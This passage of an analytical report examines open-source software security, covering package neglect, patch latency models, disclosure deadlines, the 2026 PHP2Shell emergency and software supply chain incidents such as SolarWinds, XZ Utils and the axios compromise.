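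AI also adds to the work of checking code. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* reports that false alarms from scanning tools increase workloads by 30 per cent, and that three in five teams release code faster than security reviewers can check it.

These are respondents' own estimates. The 60 per cent figure shows that many teams noticed more dependencies, but it counts a team that added three the same as one that added three hundred. It also doesn't show whether the added packages were neglected or well maintained. An AI coding tool that usually chose popular, actively maintained packages might add dependencies while reducing the share that are neglected.

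### Whether good practices predict fewer flaws

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, created Scorecard, which offers a more detailed measure of GitHub projects than the date of the last change. It scores each project from 0 to 10 on up to 18 practices, such as having a second person review each change, and combines the scores into a weighted average. If packages with high scores reliably had fewer flaws, researchers could use the scores to sort millions of packages by code quality.

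*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), the first large test, gave the opposite result. It compared the scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in them. Each extra point on the overall score went with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, though the score explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between packages.

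Code review is unlikely to cause flaws. Zahan and colleagues suggest instead that popular packages both follow better practices and attract more people who look for vulnerabilities. The packages in their sample had an average of 72 million downloads. The researchers lacked the data to adjust for popularity, so they could not separate this effect from others.

When Zahan and Williams repeated the comparison with 146,951 npm packages in 2025, packages with higher scores tended to have *fewer* vulnerabilities. They attribute the earlier result partly to its small sample. But the two studies also differed in that the 2022 study counted reported flaws, while the 2025 study counted flaws that were still open, including those in dependencies. None of the packages in the 2022 study had an unfixed flaw in the main database it used. A package with eight reported flaws, all fixed, would count as eight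 in the first study and zero in the second.

In the 2025 result, some of the relationship between scores and vulnerabilities may come from how the two were measured. Scorecard's overall score includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so a package with many of them gets a lower score by definition. Zahan and Williams also took many of their vulnerability counts from that check.

The size of the effect is unclear too. Zahan and Williams interpret their regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. However, they describe a model that works with the logarithm of the expected count. In such a model the coefficient would mean multiplying the count by

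$$e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$$

or a fall of about 75 per cent, which seems too large to be the effect of good practices alone.

The analysis of individual practices avoids the built-in relationship. Among packages matched on features such as size, age and downloads, actively maintained ones had fewer open vulnerabilities, but those that practised code review had more. The maintenance result supports treating a lack of maintenance as a sign of risk. The code review result may be another effect of scrutiny, since projects with more contributors are more likely to review code and probably attract more attention.

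Good practices did not clearly speed up repairs either. In the matched comparison, packages that scored higher on these practices took about 75 days longer to update vulnerable dependencies. The pattern reversed among larger, newer and more popular projects with more contributors. Adopting more practices may help projects with enough people to carry them out, but in small projects it may take time away from updates.

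### From a vulnerable dependency to a possible attack

Black Duck's audits found an average of 581 known vulnerabilities per codebase in 2026, up from 280 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*. A few codebases with very high counts raised the average. Most programs also don't give an attacker hundreds of usable vulnerabilities, because a program can include a vulnerable package without ever running the vulnerable code. A vulnerability is called reachable if the program can run the code that contains it.

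In the online shop described earlier, suppose the package that reads colour information has a flaw in the part that handles an old image format. In an invented group of 1,000 shops that include this package, the number open to attack might fall as follows:

| Condition | Shops remaining |
|---|---:|
| The shop includes the colour package | 1,000 |
| It has a version with the flaw | 600 |
| Its software ever runs the part for the old format | 150 |
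| Customers, and not just staff, can upload pictures | 60 |
| No earlier step blocks or converts the old format | 45 |

The flaw is reachable in 150 shops, but outsiders can use it in only 45, so a risk estimate that treated all 1,000 shops as open to attack would be about 22 times too high. The other 955 may not all stay safe, because a shop could start accepting customers' pictures next month.

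Zimmermann and colleagues' best-known finding is that up to 40 per cent of npm packages relied on code with a known, unfixed vulnerability. They traced dependencies between packages but did not check whether programs ran the vulnerable code, so attackers could probably have exploited a much smaller share. Many of the reports of unfixed vulnerabilities they inspected described deliberately malicious packages, for which no fix was possible. Even if a program never calls a malicious package's code, it has little protection, since some of these packages run code during installation.

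Checking reachability takes work, and tools that trace it can make mistakes. JavaScript programs sometimes decide which code to run only while they are running, so a tool that reads the source code can miss a route to the flaw. AI could make these checks easier, both for a company deciding which of its 581 flaws to fix first and for an attacker deciding which of the 1,000 shops are worth trying.

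### A rough distribution of neglect

Studies of npm come from different years and use different definitions, so together they give only a rough picture. Most packages have few or no dependents, so neglect is common among them but affects few other packages. Among packages that others do depend on, nearly nine in ten show no recent activity, though an unknown share of those are finished rather than neglected. Maintainers abandon perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of widely used packages each year. The few thousand most popular packages have about three maintainers on average, but some depend heavily on one person.

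A threat model could use these findings to estimate how many packages belong in each class, but not to estimate *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, because none of the studies tested how well the packages resist attack. Two packages that nobody has changed for three years would fall into the same class, even if one rounds numbers and the other opens documents from untrusted sources.

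## How fast fixes reach the systems that need them

Suppose the maintainer of the online shop's colour package learns about its flaw and writes a fix. The shop's servers still run the old code, and several people have to act before that changes. An invented timeline might look like this:

| Step | Day completed |
|---|---:|
| A researcher reports the flaw | 0 |
| The maintainer writes and tests a fix | 20 |
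| The maintainer releases a new version and announces the flaw | 25 |
| The photograph package accepts the new version | 55 |
| The shop's programmer updates the lock file | 75 |
| The shop installs the update on its servers | 80 |

Patch latency, the time from a fix's release to its installation, is 55 days here. This is a better guide to the danger than the 25 days the programmer might count from day 55, when the photograph package first accepted the fixed version, because attackers could read about the flaw from day 25.

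AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities more than the later steps, such as designing fixes. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme at the Aspen Institute, reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they couldn't design fixes fast enough.

### Days to attack and days to repair

Aspen Digital also cites a mean time to exploit of under one day, from an online dashboard called the Zero Day Clock. Aspen Digital says organisations take a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws, up from 32, but doesn't name a source for that figure.

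The two figures measure different things, so the six-week difference between them doesn't show that a typical organisation is open to attack for that long after each new flaw. The average time to exploit covers only the roughly 1.4 per cent of flaws that attackers have used.

The average time to exploit is also too low for recent flaws, because it leaves out those that attackers haven't used yet. For example, a flaw disclosed in November 2026 and first exploited in February 2027 wouldn't raise the average until February.

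The mean can also be far from the typical case. Suppose attackers first use four flaws ten days after disclosure and a fifth 38 days before disclosure. If the dataset counts use before disclosure as negative time, the mean time from disclosure to first use is 0.4 days. The median is ten days, which is how long owners had to patch four of the five flaws.

The 43-day figure depends on what "fully" means. If it means that every affected computer has the fix, one forgotten machine can add weeks. A company with 1,000 computers that patches half of the remaining ones every three days would typically take about 31 days to reach the last one, although half would be patched by day three. If it took just over four days to patch half of the remaining computers, it would finish in about 43 days. The rise from 32 to 43 days could therefore reflect a fairly small slowdown on most computers.

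Surveys of company policy are even less direct evidence of how fast fixes are installed. The British survey that Murphy and Stone cite doesn't show how many of the 32 per cent with a two-week update policy kept to it. Some of the other 68 per cent may have had automatic updates switched on without a written policy.

### WannaCry and Equifax

The WannaCry attack in 2017 shows how much damage slow patching could do before attackers had AI. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March that year. A month later, hackers published a stolen American government tool for exploiting it. The WannaCry ransomware began spreading through the same flaw on 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out. Most victims could have installed the fix in time. But general support for Windows XP had ended, and until the attack was under way, its users could get a fix only by paying Microsoft for special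 support.

Attackers breached Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. The Struts developers published a fix on 7 March 2017, and two days later Equifax told its staff to install it within 48 hours. Someone found an unpatched Equifax server on 10 March. Attackers began taking data on 13 May, and the company didn't notice until the end of July.

Equifax had a stricter policy than the two-week one in the British survey. The policy failed because the company had no complete list of the systems that ran Struts, and its scans missed the vulnerable server.

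Time to exploit is also hard to define, as the two flaws show. For Struts, it was at most three days. For the Windows flaw, it was 59 days if WannaCry counts as the first attack, but negative if the government agency's earlier secret use counts.

### What earlier attacks would change

A simple model can show how much owners lose if AI lets attackers begin sooner. Suppose that owners patch at a steady rate, so that the share of systems still unpatched halves every *h* days. The share unpatched after *t* days is

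$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If attacks begin on day *T*, the average number of days that a system then spends exposed is

$$E(T) = \int_T^\infty 2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{h}{\ln 2}\,2^{-T/h}$$

This average counts systems that are already safe on day *T* as zero. The table compares attacks that begin on day 30 with attacks that begin on day 1.

| Half-life of patching | Unpatched when attacks begin: day 30 | Day 1 | Exposed days: attacks from day 30 | From day 1 | Added days |
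|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 days | 0.1% | 79% | about 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 30 days | 50% | 98% | 22 | 42 | 21 |
| 180 days | 89% | nearly 100% | 231 | 259 | 27 |

Fast patchers lose most of their protection when attacks begin on day 1 instead of day 30. By day 30, 999 of every 1,000 of their systems have the fix, but by day 1 only about 206 do. Slow patchers have little protection to lose, since most of their systems are still unpatched on day 30.

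Owners who patch slowly gain the most days of exposure. The added exposure is the area under the curve of the share of systems still unpatched, between day 1 and day 30, so it can't exceed 29 days. It is nearly 29 days for an owner who patches nothing during that month, and only a few for one who patches quickly.

Which group suffers more added harm depends on how much each loses in a breach. If attackers are equally likely to strike any exposed system on any day, fast patchers suffer more added harm only if they lose more than about eight times as much per breach as slow patchers. That is possible, because organisations with a lot to lose have more reason to patch quickly. But if attackers strike hardest in the first few days, the fast patchers' 3.4 days matter more than the table suggests.

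The model also uses a single patching rate for everyone in a group, but groups usually include some owners who patch within days and others who take months. If half of a group has a half-life of three days and the other half has one of 180 days, the median patching time is about 13 days, but the mean is 132 days. After 90 days, 35 per cent of systems are still unpatched, whereas a single half-life of 13 days would predict less than 1 per cent. An estimate based only on the median would therefore miss most of the systems that an attacker could still reach in the third month.

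### When both sides get faster

Patching also slows down when flaws arrive faster than people can deal with them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, whichever happens first. In the model, defenders can patch only a fixed number of flaws in a given time, while attackers exploit more as the queue grows.

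They used the model to ask what happens if AI makes everything four times as fast. The figures below are rates per unit of time, such as a month.

| Case | New flaws | Most that defenders can patch | Exploits reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

If both attackers and defenders have AI, the average backlog doesn't change, but attackers exploit four times as many flaws each month. If only attackers have AI, the backlog nearly doubles and exploits increase more than sixfold.

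The reported exploit figures appear too low. If five flaws arrive each month and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, or the queue would grow forever. The same reasoning gives at least 10 and 17.5 for the other cases. The main conclusion still holds with these corrected figures, since exploits still rise fourfold when both sides use AI.

However, the increase comes entirely from the larger number of flaws. Attackers exploit about 41 per cent of flaws with or without AI, but with AI four times as many arrive. If AI sped up patching and exploitation fourfold but flaws still arrived at five a month, defenders could patch up to ten a month, the queue would almost disappear, and exploits would fall to about 0.1 a month. The result therefore depends on whether AI keeps increasing the supply of flaws. AI tools that write more code could do that indefinitely, but a search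 of old code would eventually run out of flaws.

Yun and colleagues also examined 4,410 flaws that projects had fixed between 2016 and 2024. Very long repair times were much more common than a model with a steady repair rate predicts. These were delays in writing fixes, not installing them, and the projects already received automated testing from Google. The finding is another reason to treat the half-life calculation as a rough guide.

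*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) extends the model so that attackers exploiting a flaw attract others until defenders patch it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders both find and patch flaws.

In the paper's example, each flaw leads to an average of 34 exploits without AI. When AI doubles the abilities of both attackers and defenders, the average becomes infinite. Most flaws would still lead to a limited number of exploits, but a few would stay open long enough to push the average up without limit. Since a real flaw affects a finite number of computers, the result is better read as a warning about those few flaws than as a forecast.

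This result also depends on what AI leaves unchanged. In the model, each attacker carries out one exploit, then leaves. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they exploit and leave, so the attacker group's growth rate more than triples. If both rates doubled, their formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Both models show that the outcome can depend on a single step that hasn't sped up with the others, and neither shows that equal progress must favour attackers.

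### Fixes that miss the release

Sometimes maintainers write a fix but users never receive it. Many projects develop new code in a main copy and keep separate copies for the versions people use. Maintainers must also add a security fix made in the main copy to each supported version, a step called backporting.

Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca who searches for fixes that never reached a project's latest release. Nisimi calls these omissions backport gaps and reports finding thousands, including serious ones in popular projects. The count comes from the vendor itself, and some of the gaps may be in code that few people run.

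A backport gap occurs when a flaw has been publicly fixed in a newer version of a program but not yet in an older version that people still use. This is worse than an ordinary unfixed flaw because the public fix points attackers to it. Users of the older version are still vulnerable even if they install every update on the day it comes out. Studies of patch latency can miss this problem because they start measuring only when a fix is released for the version in use.

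Nisimi found that maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. Backporting a fix to older versions takes manual work, and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects had set up tools to automate this but didn't use them, or the tools didn't work properly. Small teams are especially likely to fall behind because they spend most of their time on new features.

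AI could help with the copying, but it can also produce fixes that don't work. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study by the security research group at the software company 1Password. The group asked AI models to repair six serious flaws, all less than two months old when the study began in May 2026. The models might have seen the real fixes for older flaws during training, which would have made the test too easy.

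The study's failure rate of about half is a rough estimate because it comes from only six flaws, and newer models may do better. But the result is consistent with Heldt and colleagues' finding that some repairs stop one exploit and leave others working. A failed fix can do more harm than a late one if the owner believes the problem is solved and stops looking.

### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and agree to publish the details after a fixed period. The delay gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix, and the deadline discourages them from ignoring the report.

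Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this period from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a fix is available, instead of 45. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days.

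Anthropic gives two reasons for the change: AI can help maintainers write fixes faster, and different people using AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The second reason is stronger, because keeping a flaw secret does less good if other people will soon find it. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone else finds a flaw, the chance that it stays private is about 74 per cent over 30 days and 40 per cent over 90 days.

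But an earlier disclosure deadline prevents harm only if the fix also arrives earlier. If the maintainer still needs 90 days, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker two months to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, so many could miss the new deadline.

Anthropic allows exceptions for flaws that nobody can repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products follow. It also promises to include a suggested fix where possible, and to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many reports. The new limits don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

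Secrecy may also fail before the deadline. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects often can't avoid leaving such clues because they develop fixes in public.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two related flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, strained nearly every stage of this process. Under some conditions, the flaws allowed an outsider to take control of a web server. The emergency became known as PHP2Shell.

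The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first of these vulnerabilities back to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of it while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. The security team suspected it might be exploitable but couldn't find a way to exploit it. The team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or causing other problems. Members made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and stopped and restarted the work over many months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

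AI-assisted audits changed the team's priorities. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP for an OpenAI programme, showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Three reports in two weeks support Anthropic's point about rediscovery, although auditors studying the same program at the same time are more likely than most to find the same flaws.

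The developers now had to finish a fix they had struggled with for two years. They released it on 21 October, 71 days after the first August reports. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix. PHP might have qualified for an exception under a policy like Anthropic's, but the case shows that even a project with funding and staff can need more than 30 days to fix a flaw.

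Leaks then disrupted the plan for releasing the fix. The flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation saw several supposed exploits circulate that evening but found none that worked.

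PHP's developers moved the release forward by a day, but Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it to its own users first. According to the Foundation, attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If that record is right, PHP2Shell began as a zero-day attack, with a negative time to exploit.

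Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. InfoQ describes operators spending that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to check that they had installed it. Equifax had failed to solve much the same problems.

Many owners seem to have been slow to update even before the emergency. Greig cites an analysis by the security service VirusTotal, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15 per cent) showed versions that PHP's developers no longer support, and only 85,000 (1.7 per cent) showed the newest versions available before the emergency. The true shares could be higher because some servers hide their version. An old version number doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable, since some suppliers add security fixes without changing the number.

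Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. If so, the unpatched share would stop falling at around 50 per cent, and a half-life could not describe the whole group.

Attackers made many attempts in the first days, but few are known to have succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers built to be easy to exploit. Nobody had publicly confirmed a real victim. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later.

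The lack of confirmed victims is some evidence that AI doesn't turn every published flaw into a mass attack within a day. Security companies had spent nearly a week using AI to try to build reliable exploits, and attackers had the leaked clues and the published fix. But Trail of Bits had reportedly built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers and kept it private. Attackers could have done the same, and some victims may not have noticed or reported an attack.

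By December, people in the industry were asking whether they had overreacted, which *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses. The small number of known victims doesn't answer that question, because the rush to patch servers and take websites offline may have prevented attacks. A fair assessment would require comparing servers that received the fix in the first week with similar ones that didn't.

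Owners who reacted quickly also had to update again. PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them existed because the October fix was incomplete. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw became public two days after the October release and that its fix was still in preparation on the morning of 19 November. Even owners who installed every official update immediately had no fix for that flaw during those 27 days.

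## What software supply chain incidents exploited

Installing updates quickly protects an owner only if the updates are genuine. In a software supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with software before it reaches its users. Suppose an attacker steals the password of the colour package's maintainer and publishes a version that copies customers' card numbers. An online shop that installs every update overnight will have the malicious version by morning, but a shop that hasn't updated for a year won't.

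The thief didn't need a flaw in the colour package, so searching it for flaws would not have prevented this. The value of finding flaws faster, for attackers or defenders, therefore depends on how often these incidents start with a mistake in code rather than something else, such as a stolen password.

### What the datasets count

The Atlantic Council (2020), a think tank in Washington, compiles a dataset called Breaking Trust from public reports. The newest version, in *Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023), has 250 entries, of which 168 are attacks and 82 are disclosures of vulnerabilities that could have led to an attack. It includes nothing after September 2023.

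The Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust Database Codebook* (2020) counts an incident as an attack only if someone inserted malicious code into software to reach a target further down the supply chain. An accidental flaw that attackers exploit directly can appear in the database only as a disclosure. The codebook records how attackers gained the ability to change the software but not how well it was maintained, so the database can't show whether neglected projects are attacked more often.

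The 2021 version of *Breaking Trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues) attributes at least 32 of the 117 attacks it covers to states. The share among all supply chain attacks is probably lower than this 27 per cent, because spying gets more publicity than the theft of a few hundred dollars in cryptocurrency.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gathered 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019. The collection later grew to at least 5,942 samples. According to the project's *Unmasking Malicious Open Source Components*, its curators also merged in a separate set of PyPI malware, so the growth partly reflects better collecting. The collection can include a package only if somebody kept a copy before the registry deleted it.

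The largest of the three is OpenSSF's Malicious Packages database. It had over 15,000 reports when Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) announced it, and 225,893 in June 2026, according to Vulners, a site that indexes security data. The database covers hijacked packages, packages with misleading names and some activity by security researchers, but not ordinary vulnerabilities or break-ins at software companies, according to its *Malicious Packages* scope statement. By May 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a contributor to the database, had detected 188,538 malicious npm packages. If all of them are in the database, AWS's scanning supplied more than four fifths of it.

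Commercial totals differ even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that one security vendor counted 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that another vendor, ReversingLabs, found just over 10,000 that year. More than half of the larger total was "repository abuse", which includes spam, but the rest was still about 20 times the ReversingLabs total.

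Attackers created most malicious packages themselves, often with a name close to that of a well-known package. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) put account takeovers, in which an attacker hijacks a genuine package, below 10 per cent of weekly reports for most of the first quarter of 2026. Packages created by attackers rely on a programmer installing them by mistake, so finding flaws faster would make no difference to these attacks. But each one usually reaches few people, so the incidents that reached many need separate analysis.

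### Seven incidents compared

Time to detection in this table runs from the first malicious release to the first report, except for Log4Shell, where it starts with the version that introduced the flaw.

| Incident | How attackers got in | Upkeep | Reach | Time to detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Break-in at the supplier | Active commercial product | Up to 18,000 customers received the update | About 9 months | Spying on about 9 US agencies and 100 companies |
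| Log4Shell, 2021 | Accidental flaw | Active, run by volunteers | Very wide, no reliable count | About 8 years | Many attacks, no reliable total |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Maintainer's misplaced trust | One overburdened volunteer | Mostly test versions of Linux | 5 weeks | None known |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen credentials | Mixed, many active | Over 1,000 packages | Hours to days | Stolen credentials, and a linked $8.5m theft |
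| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing token | Active | 119,000 downloads | 79 minutes | Exposed credentials, no reliable total |
| axios, March 2026 | Deceived maintainer | Active | About 100m downloads a week, all versions | About 40 minutes | No reliable total |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Hijacked account, original route unknown | Active | 400 to 2,200 packages and related files | About a day at most | Stolen credentials, no reliable total |

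Of the seven well-known cases here, only Log4Shell began with an accidental flaw in the code that people installed. Seven such cases can't reliably show how often incidents begin this way, but they do show that attackers can get in many other ways.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep a record of what they do. In 2013 its developers added a feature that, in some circumstances, let an outsider run code on a computer that used the library. An engineer at Alibaba reported the problem privately in November 2021, and it became public in December.

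Finding flaws faster would have mattered a great deal here, because this one existed for eight years. In that time, a good enough tool could have let a defender quietly remove the flaw or an attacker secretly access an enormous number of systems.

Log4j was short of money and security review, but its volunteers were active and released a fix within weeks of the vulnerability report. A measure of neglect based on recent code changes would therefore not have identified the project as neglected.

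The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reviewed the incident in 2022. It had not learned of any significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. Even so, one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 18 years of work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

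### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence broke into the company and added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to Orion updates. They inserted it while SolarWinds' systems were assembling each release, so it never appeared in the company's stored source code, and even a perfect search of that code would have missed it.

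XZ Utils is a set of free data compression tools that many Linux systems include. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years and said publicly that he had little capacity for it. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor.

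Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ. The backdoor had not yet reached the main stable versions of Linux.

The XZ attacker benefited from the project's neglect, but the usual measures of neglect would have improved during the attack, because XZ went from one active maintainer to two and changes became more frequent. Tools like Scorecard give projects higher scores for recent activity, so the attacker's own work would have raised XZ's score. Searching the public source code would have revealed part of the backdoor but not an essential piece, which was only in the release files.

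### Stolen credentials for popular packages

Axios, which JavaScript programs use to send requests over the internet, is well-known and still maintained. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces an account of the attack by Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited Saayman to a convincing workspace with fake staff profiles, and held a video meeting there. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The supposed update was malware that gave the attackers access to his npm account.

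The approach had begun about two weeks earlier. The attackers published a malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. Other people noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings, which the attackers deleted using Saayman's account. Another contributor contacted npm directly, and the registry removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models, got in through Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai, they first exploited a mistake in the setup of Trivy's code repository to steal a token, a kind of password for automated systems. They used it to tamper with Trivy and collect further tokens. LiteLLM's team was running Trivy, so these included one that let the attackers publish LiteLLM. This would have worked even if LiteLLM's own code had been flawless. Three days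 after LiteLLM, the attackers reached Telnyx, a telephone software package.

Several later compromises also began with maintainers' accounts. In June 2026, attackers used a maintainer's npm account to attack Mastra, a set of tools for building AI agents, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Mastra AI supply chain attack linked to North Korean hackers*. That same month, an attacker took over a maintainer's account and republished 32 Red Hat packages, Voss notes. In August, ChainDrop, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), started from the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and other popular packages for storing temporary data. Cycode says nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into that account.

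Popular packages attract attackers. Amazon's security chief CJ Moses, quoted in The Stack, calls compromising a few of them "far more efficient than targeting organizations one at a time". He was talking about a group linked to North Korea, which Amazon blames for attacks on axios and three other npm packages. Amazon has only "medium confidence" in that attribution, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK's Sapphire Sleet*.

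### Mistakes in release systems

Some attackers exploited flaws in the automated systems that publish packages. On 11 May 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript tools (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). GitLab's advisory attributes the attack to a combination of three known kinds of weakness in the release process. In November, attackers abused the release systems of Ethersphere, a cryptocurrency project, to distribute software that stole wallet keys (The Hacker News, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware*, 2026).

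Finding flaws faster could have helped in these cases if somebody had searched the release setup. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends a free tool that detects unsafe configurations, including the kind of mistake that exposed both Trivy and TanStack. Attackers can run such searches too. The AI searches of Firefox and curl don't indicate how many such mistakes remain, because they covered the programs themselves rather than their release setups.

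Repairing a release system may not be enough either. After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly. In October, attackers published malicious versions again. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces this to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. An approval step adds little protection when attackers can complete it themselves. In this case, they used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, according to Arghire (2026) in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

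Stronger account rules seem to help across a whole registry. ReversingLabs' count of malware on PyPI fell from 1,575 in 2024 to 891 in 2025. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* reports that ReversingLabs credits trusted publishing and compulsory multi-factor authentication. But some attackers may have moved to npm, where the count rose. The improvement also may not have lasted, since OpenSourceMalware saw PyPI malware growing again in early 2026, faster than npm malware in percentage terms.

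### Two separate risks

Rating code from neglected to audited captures the risk that attackers exploit an accidental flaw, but not the risk that they publish a malicious version. In a hypothetical example, a neglected package has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a breach through a flaw and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one through a malicious release. For a popular, audited package, the chance is 0.1 per cent through a flaw and 0.5 per cent through a malicious release, because its code has fewer flaws but attackers gain more by stealing its maintainer's password.

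| Invented package | Total risk now | If AI triples flaw risk | If AI triples release risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neglected | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Audited and popular | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If AI mainly helps attackers find flaws, most of the added risk falls on the neglected package, but the audited package becomes the more dangerous of the two if AI mainly helps attackers deceive maintainers.

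Neglect can also raise the risk of a malicious release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that researchers have found *weak-link* signals on npm, including maintainers whose domains had expired. An abandoned account may also have an old password and nobody watching for unexpected releases.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version, which exposed them to the March attack. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", in which software ignores any release less than, say, three days old. A cooldown of that length would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and axios, which the registries withdrew in under four hours. It wouldn't have stopped the XZ or SolarWinds backdoors, which went unnoticed for weeks or months.

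A cooldown also delays security fixes unless the owner makes an exception for them. PyPI says two widely used update tools make this exception by default. That seems sensible, but it relies on distinguishing a real security fix from a malicious release presented as one.

### Where AI played a part

No public investigation has reported a role for AI in SolarWinds, Log4Shell or XZ. A language model could now reduce the work needed for a deception like the two-year one behind XZ, but people carried that one out without any known help from AI.

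In the axios attack, AI's role is only suspected. Saayman compared the attackers' method to that of a campaign Google had linked to AI-assisted deception, and said they had copied the founder's likeness. But the likeness could have been a photograph, and Saayman didn't say the people in the meeting were computer-generated.

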